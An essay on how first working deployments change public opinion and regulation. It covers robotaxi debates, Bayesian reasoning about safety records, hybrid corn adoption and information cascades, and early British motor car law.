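# How first working deployments change public opinion and regulation, from early motor cars to driverless taxis

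## The claim, and the objections a working example can answer

Governments have banned or restricted motor cars, in vitro fertilisation, ocean flights by twin-engine airliners and supersonic flight over land. Many cities and states are now deciding whether to admit driverless taxis, or robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver aboard. Supporters of a restricted technology often predict that once it visibly works somewhere, the sensible objections will fall away and other places will follow. They are describing a first working deployment, which is the first time a technology, used in ordinary conditions by or on people other than its developers, visibly does what its makers promised. "Demonstration" is a broader term that covers any public showing or trial, including one on a closed track with the inventor at the controls.

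The Economist's *Unleash the robotaxi revolution* (2025) is a good example of the argument. It opens with San Francisco and Shenzhen, where robotaxis already operate. Waymo, an American company, made 2.2 million robotaxi trips in California between April and June 2025, five times as many as a year earlier, and the Chinese company Baidu provided the same number across 16 mostly Chinese cities. The article argues that robotaxis are very probably saving lives already, because they have fewer accidents than human drivers, and that Western safety rules are holding back progress.

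The strong form of the claim is that one visible success removes every rational objection, so anyone who still objects must be prejudiced or badly informed. The weak form is that a success removes doubts about whether the technology can work at all and reduces doubts about whether it is safe. Whether either form holds depends a good deal on what people were objecting to.

### What people object to

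In practice, opposition usually mixes several kinds of objection. *A lot of arguments for legalizing autonomous vehicles in your city*, an essay by a supporter who listened to a Boston City Council meeting "with horror", gives a hostile but useful account of the debate. One speaker said Waymo was only interested in not paying human drivers. A council member strongly implied that valuable new technology always makes us value people less. Other remarks implied that the cars could never drive as well as a person.

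The complaint about driving ability is empirical, because it rests on a factual claim that evidence could overturn. The complaint about drivers' pay is distributional. It concerns who gains and loses, and it can hold even if the cars drive perfectly. The remark about valuing people comes closest to an objection of principle, which holds that a thing is wrong in itself, whatever its results. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Are the New Data Centres* criticises a purer example, the view that human connection is the essence of a taxi ride, on which a driverless ride lacks what matters however smoothly it goes.

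The scope of the strong claim depends on what "rational" means. If a rational objection is one that evidence could overturn, the claim covers only disputes about facts and excludes complaints about wages and human contact by definition. But "rational" could also describe an objection that someone holds for good reasons, consistently with what they care about. Many distributional and principled objections meet that definition, and a flawless ride doesn't answer them, because a taxi driver, for example, can object to losing her income without being mistaken about the facts.

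Success can strengthen objections about who gains and who loses from a technology, because robotaxis threaten drivers' wages only if they work reliably. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) gives the example of mechanical tomato pickers in California, which large farms adopted rapidly but small growers could not afford. Thousands of growers had to give up tomatoes. Job losses and inequality, as well as technical performance, affect Americans' trust in driverless cars, according to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*.

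Cities have a similar complaint. Axios' *Robotaxis hit the accelerator in growing list of cities nationwide* (2023) reported that many cities felt like test beds, bearing a risk they did not control for no clear benefit. The Autopian's *Robotaxis Create No Net Positive* recounts that the outgoing head of San Francisco's transit agency, who had watched the taxis work in his own city, still saw no net benefit for the wider population. A deployment can help answer the factual questions in these objections, such as how many drivers lose work and what happens to fares. But a levy or a compensation scheme may do more to settle the objections than another million successful trips.

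Most of the worry about driverless cars in one US survey was about danger, which evidence can address. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, including letting it drive a car with no human on board. Of the people who judged that item, 94% called it risky, 38% said it reduced accountability and 28% called it unnatural, while 35% saw a benefit to someone. Mean acceptability was 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below neutral. Each participant saw only a dozen items, so roughly 70 people judged this one and the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 94% and 28% is far too wide to be noise.

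Concerns about accountability are harder for a working example to answer. *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them*, a British poll by The Harris Poll, found that 59% of respondents were concerned about liability and responsibility if something went wrong. Careful driving makes the question of who pays come up less often, but someone still has to write a rule to settle it.

A larger American survey, Friis and Riley's *Performance or Principle* (2025), collected ratings of 940 occupations to separate objections to AI's performance from objections on principle. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants considered each job first with AI as it stood, then with AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Another 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual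 leadership, stayed off-limits at any level of performance. The remaining 30% or so still lacked public support without being taboo, and that is where one would look for worries about how the gains are shared. The survey told participants to assume the better performance, which a real deployment has to demonstrate.

It is hard to tell from a questionnaire who objects on principle. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) found that 64% of its US sample opposed such food, and that 71% of those opponents wanted it prohibited no matter the risks and benefits. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply in the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, disputed that this opposition was absolute. Among the self-declared absolutists, perceived harm explained 30 times more of the variation in moral judgement than disgust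 did. If the reply is right, some people who say "whatever the benefits" object because they believe the food is dangerous, and years of safe use might change their minds. The same doubt applies to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which most opponents of AI said that their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. They were predicting their own reactions, and a working deployment tests such predictions.

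### How far one success should move a careful observer

The objection "It cannot be done" is the easiest to answer, because one genuine counterexample refutes it. A demonstration that relies on a hidden remote driver or a staged route would not count.

"It is too dangerous" is a claim about a rate, and a single success says little about a rate. Bayes's rule gives the size of the proper adjustment. To compare two hypotheses, an observer takes the odds she gave them beforehand and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

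$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{dangerous})}$$

The first successful robotaxi trip refutes the objection that the technology is impossible, but it is almost no evidence against the objection that it is too dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe service has one serious crash per million trips and a dangerous one has ten, and that an observer starts out thinking each is equally likely. A trip without a crash is only about 1.000009 times as likely with the safe service as with the dangerous one, so watching one raises her confidence that the service is safe from 50% to 50.0002%.

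Longer records need a way to count rare events. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate $\lambda$ per trip, the number of crashes in $n$ trips follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k \text{ crashes}) = \frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}$$

The chance of seeing none is therefore $e^{-\lambda n}$. After 100,000 trips without a crash, the observer should be about 71% confident that the service is the safe one, and after 500,000, about 99% confident. If the first 100,000 trips had included one serious crash, her confidence should have been only about 20%, so one crash can outweigh many trips without one.

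The same formula yields the rule of three. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$, which gives $\lambda n = \ln 20$, or very nearly 3. So if no event occurs in $n$ trials, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A thousand rides without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as 3 per thousand, which would be unacceptably high for a taxi service. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some of those surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their keyhole operations.

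*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example that shows both the rule of three and its main weakness. An old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. But the rule ignores what doctors already knew. Suppose an observer expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. The paper expresses this belief as a beta distribution, a flexible curve over possible rates, which here carries as much weight as having already seen 28 patients with 0.042 reactions among them. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the observer's expected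 risk falls to 0.022%, and the observer is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

So the same data give a bound of 1.8% or 0.11%, depending on what the observer assumed beforehand. Two careful people can watch the same deployment and reasonably disagree about how much it proved. Someone who sees a robotaxi as a cautious driver with better eyes can start from a familiar risk, but someone who sees it as a new kind of machine that may fail in new ways cannot.

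This arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble the cases one cares about. A thousand rides on dry suburban streets give an upper bound for the crash rate only on streets like those. The Manhattan Institute's *Four Bad Arguments Against Waymo* responds to the claim that robotaxis won't work in New York even if they work in San Francisco or London by saying that nobody will know until someone tries. That is a fair case for a local trial, but it also implies that success elsewhere had not settled the question.

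### Seeing results and seeing other users

Few people do sums like these before making up their minds. Most, according to Rogers, rely on the opinion of someone like themselves who has already adopted the thing, and scientific studies matter mainly to the very earliest adopters. He lists five attributes that speed up diffusion, the spread of a new practice or technology through a population over time:

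- **Relative advantage:** how much better it seems than what it replaces.
- **Compatibility:** how well it fits people's values, experience and needs.
- **Complexity:** how hard it seems to understand and use. This one slows adoption.
- **Trialability:** how far people can experiment with it on a small scale first.
- **Observability:** how easily others can see its results.

In the studies Rogers collected, these attributes explained between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread, though he admits the evidence for trialability alone is not strong.

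A first deployment works mostly by letting people try a technology and see it in use, which Rogers calls trialability and observability. Trying a little at a time lowers the risk, as when Iowa farmers planted hybrid corn on part of their land before committing to it. A robotaxi is easy to try because a passenger can take a single ride, but pedestrians become part of the same trial without choosing to. Rogers's theory is mainly about people deciding for themselves, but allowing a technology that puts bystanders at risk is a collective decision, and collective decisions tend to be slower. American towns added fluoride to their water sooner when a mayor or city manager decided than when the question went to a referendum.

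Observability covers both whether people can see a technology in use and whether they can see its results. *Development of an Instrument to Measure the Perceptions of Adopting an Information Technology Innovation* (Moore and Benbasat, 1991) measured the two separately for office computers, as "visibility" (I see them on many desks) and "result demonstrability" (the results of using one are apparent to me). Anyone in the right district can see robotaxis carrying passengers, but nobody can see their crash rate from the pavement, because a low rate reflects crashes that did not happen.

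The economist Peyton Young models the same distinction mathematically in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009). In what Young calls social learning, people adopt an innovation once earlier adopters' results convince them that it is worth having. In a social threshold model, they adopt once enough others have, regardless of how well it has worked. Treating other people's adoption as a reason to adopt is known as social proof. It can be sensible if those people knew something, but it can also produce an information cascade, in which each person copies earlier choices and ignores their own information.

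Some evidence suggests that other people's influence is strongest before first use. Karahanna and colleagues (1999) studied the arrival of Windows software in a single organisation. Social pressure alone determined whether people who had not yet adopted the software intended to, while existing users' intentions to keep using it depended only on their own attitude to it. A study of one piece of software in one organisation is weak support for a general law, but it is a reason not to treat a rise in public approval as proof that anyone has weighed the safety evidence.

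Judging what a deployment achieved requires knowing which objection it was meant to answer, since a public that mainly feared for its jobs had little reason to be won over by a good safety record. It also matters who checked the result, because developers have an interest in announcing success and a rate is easy to misreport. Other influences on the rules matter too, since a law that changes soon after a success may owe more to lobbying or to pressure from a rival country. Opinion and law are separate questions, because legislators can permit a technology that most voters dislike, and a popular technology can stay illegal for years. Opinion data are also subject to a selection effect. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, but people who already liked AI were presumably quicker to try it.

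## Farm demonstrations and hybrid corn: learning from neighbours

Researchers studying farming made some of the first good measurements of what happens after a new method visibly works. The methods were legal, so farmers who ignored them did so by choice.

### Seventy acres at Terrell

By the winter of 1903, farmers around Terrell, Texas, had had several poor harvests. E. H. R. Green, a railroad president who wanted better farming in the county, invited Seaman Knapp of the US Department of Agriculture to speak, according to The Houston Post (1919). Knapp convinced local businessmen to raise $900 to cover any crop losses, and Walter C. Porter agreed to farm seventy acres as Knapp instructed, according to the Saddle and Sirloin Portrait Foundation's *Seaman Asahel Knapp*. With its story, the Houston Post printed simple advice that farmers should plant the best seed available in rows four feet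 apart, cultivate intensively and take on no more land than they could handle well.

A good crop on a government-run model farm proves little about what an indebted cotton grower could manage, because officials chose the land and hired the hands, and the Treasury can cover the losses of a bad year. Porter was an ordinary farmer on his own land, so if he did well, sceptical neighbours could not easily argue that the methods needed an expert or a public budget.

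The guarantee got the trial started, since without it one man would have carried the whole risk of an experiment that everyone else could learn from. But a neighbour without such a fund might reasonably wonder whether he should copy a man who had one. A profitable season partly answers this, because a farmer who makes money doesn't need the fund. Still, one year on one farm can't show how often the methods fail, or whether the profit was due to the methods or the weather.

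The Terrell farm also did not show what would happen on other soils. Knapp's report on the farm is dated 17 February 1904. Eight days later, a newspaper in another Texas town, The Marlin Democrat, reported that local businessmen had met a representative of the department who had come to propose a demonstration farm (*Two Demonstration Farms*, 1904). The businessmen wanted two, one on the black land and one in the river bottom. They evidently thought that success on one kind of soil was weak evidence about the other.

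Porter's success was one reason the department hired several demonstration agents across the region. Another was the boll weevil, which was then destroying Texas cotton. The Marlin Democrat's *Plans for Improved Farming* (1904) describes a second government agent explaining that the aim was to defeat the cotton pests as well as to raise yields. Farmers who expected to lose much of their crop anyway risked little by trying something new.

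### How hybrid corn spread in Iowa

Hybrid corn is much better documented. Breeders produce it by crossing inbred lines, and it yields more and tolerates drought better than the older open-pollinated corn. Farmers could replant the older corn from their own harvest, but hybrid seed loses its advantage when replanted, so they have to buy it every year. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026) gives the early price as $10 or $12 a bushel at the start of the Great Depression, when ordinary seed cost 50 cents or nothing.

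Hybrids covered less than 1% of Iowa's corn acres in 1932, 6% in 1935 and about 99% by 1942. That year the state's Agricultural Experiment Station paid for a study of how this had happened. The sociologist Bryce Ryan sent his assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

Adoption dates in the two communities followed a bell-shaped curve, with a few farmers adopting early, many in the middle and a few late. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and Diffusion of Hybrid Corn Seed in Two Iowa Communities*, note that some farmers were using the seed ten years or more before others. Lack of awareness explains little of the delay, since farmers planted hybrid corn an average of nine years after first hearing of it, according to the figure usually taken from Ryan and Gross's interviews. *How Farm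 People Accept New Ideas*, an Iowa pamphlet, gives seven years.

Most farmers first heard of hybrid seed from salesmen, but they gave their neighbours as the main reason for trying it. The seed companies encouraged small first plantings. Pioneer, the best-known of them, gave away eight-pound bags of seed, worth about $1.50 at early prices. It also promoted "half and half" fields, with hybrid in one half and the farmer's usual corn in the other. This was a better experiment than Porter's seventy acres because both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer.

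There are two reasons to be careful with the finding about neighbours. Farmers in 1942 were recalling decisions that were sometimes more than a decade old, and people are not very reliable about why they changed their minds. Some neighbours were also salesmen. Pioneer recruited reputable local farmers as "farmer-salesmen" who could explain the benefits to their friends, so a farmer who credited a neighbour may have been persuaded by someone selling the seed.

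### Profit, propaganda and drought

Economists had a simpler explanation, which was money. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each state and crop district:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year $t$. The ceiling $K$ is the share at which adoption levels off, the slope $b$ sets how fast adoption approaches that ceiling, and $a$ sets when adoption starts. With a ceiling of 100%, the Iowa figures for 1935 and 1942 imply a slope of about 1.05 a year, which means the odds that a given acre carried hybrid corn nearly tripled every year. The halfway point fell between the 1937 and 1938 seasons.

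Starting dates differed because a hybrid bred for Iowa did not suit Alabama, and because breeders and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to earn most. Griliches attributed differences in slopes and ceilings at least partly to how much farmers in each area stood to gain by switching.

The S-shaped curve fits both this account and the sociologists'. Adoption follows a logistic curve if it spreads through contact between adopters and non-adopters. But Griliches later named rising hybrid yields and falling seed prices as the main driving forces, and those could bring in one group of farmers after another without any of them talking. Griliches (1960) pointed out that combines, corn pickers and balers had spread along similar curves.

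The two accounts largely explain different things. Profit is good at explaining why Iowa adopted hybrid corn before Alabama, but less good at explaining a ten-year spread among farmers in the same two communities, who had much the same climate and could buy the same seed. Neighbours, temperament and spare cash could help explain that spread.

Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, disputes that profit drove adoption, even in Iowa. He argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936 and that early adopters were responding to a sustained propaganda campaign by the Department of Agriculture. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture who directed the campaign, had founded Pioneer and still had a financial stake in it. Sutch attributes later adoption to the droughts of 1934 and 1936. Someone at Pioneer also told DTN/Progressive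 Farmer that the droughts "really allowed hybrids to shine".

If Sutch is right, hybrid corn does little to support the idea that a working example is enough to persuade people. The seed had been on sale since the mid-1920s, but a decade later it was planted on barely 6% of Iowa's corn acres. Adoption then grew partly because drought tested the seed harshly and publicly, which gave farmers new evidence. But government promotion, better varieties and cheaper seed also helped, and we can't tell from state-level adoption figures how much each contributed.

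### When everyone copies

A farmer who says he planted hybrid corn because his neighbour did may have seen his neighbour's yield, or he may have simply copied the choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out what happens when people can see only what others chose.

Suppose a new seed is equally likely to be good or bad, and farmers gain as much from planting a good one as they lose from planting a bad one. Each farmer has one private clue about whether the seed is good, and the clue is right 70% of the time. The farmers decide one after another whether to plant, and each can see what earlier farmers decided but not their clues or harvests.

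Ada goes first and has only her own clue, so she follows it. Ben can work out Ada's clue from her choice. If his clue agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose that Ada and Ben both adopted, and that Cora's clue says the seed is bad. Ada's clue must have been good. Ben's probably was, though he may have had a bad clue and tossed a coin. With a good seed, Ben would follow Ada 85% of the time (a good clue 70% of the time, plus half of the remaining 30%). With a bad seed he would do so 65% of the time. By Bayes's rule, Cora's odds that the seed is good are

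$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.85}{0.65} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.31$$

The three fractions stand for Ada's choice, Ben's choice and Cora's own clue. Odds of 1.31 mean a 57% chance that the seed is good, so Cora adopts it against her own evidence. She would also have adopted it with a good clue, so the next farmer learns nothing from her choice. Dan is therefore in the same position as Cora and adopts too, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade, and it forms even though each farmer is choosing sensibly.

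If Ada and Ben disagree, their choices cancel out and Cora starts afresh, as if she were Ada. The chances after two farmers are:

| Ada and Ben's choices | If the seed is good | If the seed is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| Both reject | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| They differ, and the process restarts | 21% | 21% |

Because a disagreement only restarts the process, the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong choice is $0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595)$, or 24.7%. About a quarter of cascades are wrong. The general formula for the chance of a correct one, when private clues are right with probability $p$, is

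$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1 - p + p^2)}$$

A farmer who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, and watching the whole county would raise that to only 75%. If a hundred farmers instead compared their clues and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Cascades also start quickly, with fewer than one crowd in 2,000 still undecided after ten farmers.

The result gets worse if the first person to choose is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. Everybody then copies that person immediately, so the whole group's decision depends on one person's information. A company that first wins over a respected local farmer may therefore win over the rest of the district, whether or not the product is good.

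### Why harvests matter more than choices

A cascade of thousands of people can be based on the private clues of only two, so it is fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private clue can be enough to break it. In one of their calculations, where each clue is right 75% of the time, the crowd is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person 81% of the time. This rises to 98% if about ten pieces of public information appear before then.

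Visible results are public information of this kind. Suppose that, among the farmers with 70% clues, Ada and Ben both rejected the seed. Everyone after them rejects it too, because their choices leave only a 25% chance that it is good. Then someone plants it where everyone can see the harvest, which is as informative as a clue, turning out well 70% of the time with good seed and 30% with bad. One good harvest raises the chance that the seed is good to 43%. A farmer with a bad clue still rejects it, but a farmer with a good clue now reaches 64% and plants, so people are using their own information again. After three good harvests in a row, even farmers with bad clues would plant.

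A cascade in which everyone plants a bad seed tends to correct itself, because each disappointing crop is fresh evidence against the seed. But if everyone refuses a good seed, there are no crops to look at and the mistake can last indefinitely, so someone has to be persuaded, paid or insured to go first. Without the $900 at Terrell, the county might never have seen that harvest.

But people who can see each other's results may still miss the better option. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of models of social learning, gives an example with two options whose results become public as soon as anyone tries them. One option yields either 1 or −1, and the other yields either 2 or −2. If people start with the first option and it yields 1, they may stay with it forever and never find out that the other would have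 yielded 2.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested in 1992 that the nine-year lag in Iowa was a cascade of rejection, which new information about the corn seed eventually broke. That's possible, but the lag can be explained without a cascade. In a depression, a sensible farmer might well hesitate to pay twenty times the usual price for seed, whatever his neighbours did. And a farmer who tests the seed on a few acres is gathering his own evidence rather than following others, as people do in a cascade.

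In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, adoption of a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. People could see the yield from the road, but they could judge the taste only once they had been eating the corn. The hybrid had succeeded on yield, which outsiders thought was important, but the growers also cared about taste.

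### Thresholds

People who learn from others' choices or harvests are trying to work out whether a new thing is any good. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyses crowds whose members need not ask that question. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Joining a riot, for example, is safer when a hundred people are already rioting.

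Suppose a town has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts unprompted, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would follow. An outsider who saw everyone act in one town and only one person act in the other would probably conclude that the towns had very different views, even though they differ only in one person's threshold.

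An excellent demonstration could therefore fail to spread because nobody was willing to be the second adopter, while a mediocre one could spread across a district. Promoters should publish results when people are unsure whether a technology works, but recruit a few more early users when people are waiting for others to adopt it first.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a farmer is learning from his neighbours or conforming to them. A cautious farmer may wait until five neighbours have planted because five harvests are better evidence than one, but a farmer who merely dislikes standing out would behave the same way.

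### Pineapples in Ghana

To tell learning from imitation, researchers need data on who talks to whom, what each person did and how it turned out. Conley and Udry collected these data for *Learning About a New Technology* (2008) in three villages in southern Ghana, where farmers were moving from maize and cassava to pineapples for export to Europe. Fewer than 10% grew pineapple in 1990, and more than 46% by 1997. Farmers disagreed about how much fertilizer the new crop needed. The agriculture ministry recommended more than ten times the average amount they used, and almost nobody followed its advice.

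Between 1996 and 1998, interviewers visited 180 households about every six weeks. They asked each farmer whether he had ever gone to any of seven randomly chosen people from his village for advice about his farm. The typical farmer had just two such contacts.

To test whether farmers were learning from their contacts or merely imitating them, Conley and Udry compared the profit on each plot with the profits on nearby plots that had received similar amounts of fertilizer at about the same time. They treated a higher profit than this benchmark as good news about that amount of fertilizer, and a lower one as bad news. Farmers who were learning would move towards amounts that had done surprisingly well for their contacts and away from those that had done surprisingly badly, whereas imitators would copy their contacts regardless of the results.

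They found that farmers learned from their contacts' results. When a farmer's contacts did badly with the amount of fertilizer he was using himself, he became much more likely to change it. A one-standard-deviation increase in such bad news raised the chance that he would start or stop using fertilizer by 59 percentage points, from a typical 13%. He also moved towards amounts that had worked unexpectedly well for his contacts, whether they were higher or lower than his own.

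Neighbours can also behave alike because they get the same rain, so Conley and Udry controlled for what farmers on nearby plots were doing, whether or not they were contacts. They also repeated the analysis on maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow. The same pattern did not appear there, as it should have if shared weather or simple conformity were producing the results. As one would expect if farmers were learning, newcomers to pineapple responded strongly to good news, while veterans showed no sign of responding. Farmers also paid more attention to news from veterans and from people about as wealthy as themselves.

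This is good evidence, but it comes from 107 changes in fertilizer use by 47 farmers, so the size of the effects is uncertain. All 47 already grew pineapple. The study shows that they learned from each other how to grow it, but too few farmers took up the crop during those two years to test whether the same contacts had persuaded anyone to start. If people who learn readily from others are also the first to adopt, the results overstate how much everyone else would learn.

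Other studies offer less support for the idea that people learn from their neighbours. A famous one from the 1950s found that doctors took up a new antibiotic through their social contacts, but later researchers argued that the effect disappears after accounting for drug companies' marketing. Conley and Udry also cite a randomised experiment in western Kenya that gave some farmers information about how profitable fertilizer was and tracked whom they knew. Neither neighbours' results nor the farmers' own experience had much influence on whether they used fertilizer.

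## Motor cars in Britain, 1895 to 1903

The first British motorists had to break the law to show that their cars worked. In early 1895 the law required a car to have a crew of three, one of them walking ahead, and limited it to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns. A handful of enthusiasts then drove in public at two or three times those speeds, and in 1896 Parliament raised the limit for light cars to 14 mph. Most of the parliamentary record points to causes of the change other than these demonstrations.

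### Rules written for traction engines

The Locomotive Acts were a series of laws from 1861 onward that controlled steam engines on public roads. Most of these engines did farm work. They could be nine feet wide and weigh 14 tons, and they travelled between farms on lanes that were sometimes only twelve or fourteen feet across. Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates, shows that in April 1865 members complained of fatal accidents, blocked lanes, weak bridges and repair bills that fell on local ratepayers. They also argued at length about horses, because an engine could cause an accident just by frightening one.

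The promoters of the 1865 Act, now remembered as the "Red Flag Act" and a classic example of stifling regulation, presented it as a relief. The 1861 Act had allowed 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns, but let the Home Secretary restrict engines wherever local people complained. In several districts he had confined them to the night, when farmers could hardly get them into a field. According to Hansard, the Earl of Hardwicke told the Lords that appeals to this power had almost stopped the engines. The new Act replaced the power with fixed precautions. The speed limits fell to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, drivers could not sound their whistles, and a third crew member had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warning riders and helping horses past.

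The walking man was justified only if horses were likely to panic without him, and some members had evidence against this. One MP had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester and Chatham that engines had used their narrow streets for seven years without an accident. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats "without frightening a single horse". Parliament imposed the walking man anyway, and Caithness himself thought him a good idea. His drive showed that a careful driver could avoid frightening horses, but the law also had to cover careless drivers.

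In 1877 an MP cited evidence that the red flag carried ahead of traction engines frightened horses, according to Hansard. Parliament dropped the flag from national law the next year and let the man walking ahead of the engine be as close as 20 yards. Counties could now charge engine owners up to £10 a year for a licence, and some kept the flag in their by-laws. In July 1883 an excursion party in Derbyshire had an accident when its horses took fright at a traction engine, and the MP who raised the matter called such accidents frequent, according to Hansard.

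### 133 horses and two ponies

Evelyn Ellis bought a Panhard, a French car with a Daimler engine, in 1894 and used it in France. On 5 July 1895 (the date given in the Science Museum Group's *Motor car*), he drove it 56 miles from Micheldever in Hampshire to his house at Datchet, near Windsor. His passenger, Frederick Simms, wrote an account of the drive, which is quoted in Macdonald's *Reminiscences*, a chapter of Harmsworth's *Motors and Motor-Driving* (1902). According to the chapter, Ellis hoped the police would summon him to court and so draw attention to the law, but they generally looked at his ordinary carriage licence and let him go.

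According to the log in Motor Sport's *Ellis's 1895 Run*, the pair left at 9.26 in the morning and cruised at 8 to 12 mph, stopping for water, meals and oil. They drove for about five and a half hours, excluding stops. Of the 133 horses they met, two shied, both ponies.

Counting horses was a good idea because it addressed the reason for the rule that a man walk ahead of the car, which a record of speed or comfort could not do. Only two of the 133 horses shied (1.5%), far fewer than would be expected if horses usually panicked when a machine approached without warning. If these horses were typical, the true share was below about 4.7% with 95% confidence.

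But the log is much weaker evidence about injuries, which had worried members in 1865. Simms reported no accidents in 133 encounters, so by the rule of three, the accident rate was below about 2.3% per encounter, with 95% confidence. A town where cars and horses met a thousand times a day could have had more than 20 accidents a day and still been consistent with the log. The figures also come from one driver on one fine summer day, and Simms later set up Daimler's British business.

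Other motorists had more trouble with horses. In December 1895 the Koosens, a couple from Southsea, frightened an unattended horse harnessed to a milk cart, and the horse bolted and scattered the cans. A few weeks later Mr Koosen got out to hold some unattended horses, and his wife drove the car into the kerb and smashed its frame. T. R. B. Elliot, driving in Scotland, avoided complaints by stopping for almost every horse he met. Macdonald includes all this even though he was an enthusiast who blamed opposition to cars on prejudice and pig-headedness.

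### Shows and summonses

Sir David Salomons, the mayor of Tunbridge Wells, put on Britain's first motor show on 15 October 1895. Only a few hundred people attended, according to a 1908 report reprinted in Grace's Guide's *1895 Horseless Carriage Exhibition*. They saw five vehicles: two cars, a motor tricycle, a fire engine and a small steam tractor for pulling carriages. *Like a Horseless Carriage* (Sale, 1996) describes the tractor snorting and dropping burning cinders. The procession was so slow on the grass that a pedal-powered tandem overtook it. The vehicles reached 12 to 14 mph on the road back to town, and the police did not mind.

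The show proved that cars could move under their own power and go downhill quite fast, but it proved little about their reliability. Some demonstrations also put people off. Macdonald took friends to another show, at the Crystal Palace in London, where a single car came out of its shed and drove along the terrace, jingling, smelling and smoking. When he talked about the future of motoring, his friends stared past him and said nothing.

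In February 1896 Ellis drove the Prince of Wales around the Imperial Institute in London. The Prince reportedly complained that the speed frightened him, but he later agreed to be patron of a motor show. His approval was social proof, since people are likely to copy someone so prominent, but it added no evidence about safety.

Unlike Ellis, some motorists were prosecuted. Some drivers of light vehicles believed the law would treat their vehicles as carriages. John Henry Knight had built a small petrol car, and a police superintendent stopped his assistant in Farnham on 17 October 1895, two days after the Tunbridge Wells show. Magistrates fined both men half a crown plus costs for using a locomotive without a licence. Other magistrates fined Mr Koosen a shilling. Elliot drove to Berwick by night to get a clear road. When he stopped for a picnic by the town hall at three in the morning, all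 13 policemen on duty soon gathered around him. He was fined sixpence, with costs of 19s 6d.

Ellis's trouble-free drives had left it unclear whether the law covered light petrol cars, and these cases showed that it did. Lord Harris, who introduced the government's Bill in the Lords, said that the most serious obstacle to light vehicles was the broad legal definition of a locomotive. As an example, he cited a court ruling that even a motorised tricycle needed three attendants (Hansard, 23 April 1896). A prosecution could therefore help the reformers more than another drive without incident, as Ellis had evidently realised.

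### What members of Parliament cited

The government had decided to change the law before Ellis made his journey. On 2 May 1895 Dadabhai Naoroji, an MP, asked about the electric and petroleum vehicles that ran freely in Paris. According to Hansard, George Shaw-Lefevre, the minister in charge of local government, replied that he was about to introduce a Bill. He presented it on 17 June, 18 days before Ellis's drive. In Hansard he cites a petroleum carriage that had travelled from Paris to Bordeaux at 15 mph. Before Simms reported his count, Shaw-Lefevre had also answered the old objection about horses, telling the House that these carriages frightened horses no more than ordinary traffic did.

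The government then resigned and the Bill lapsed. Macdonald gives this as the reason Ellis brought his car to England, so the Bill helped to cause the drive.

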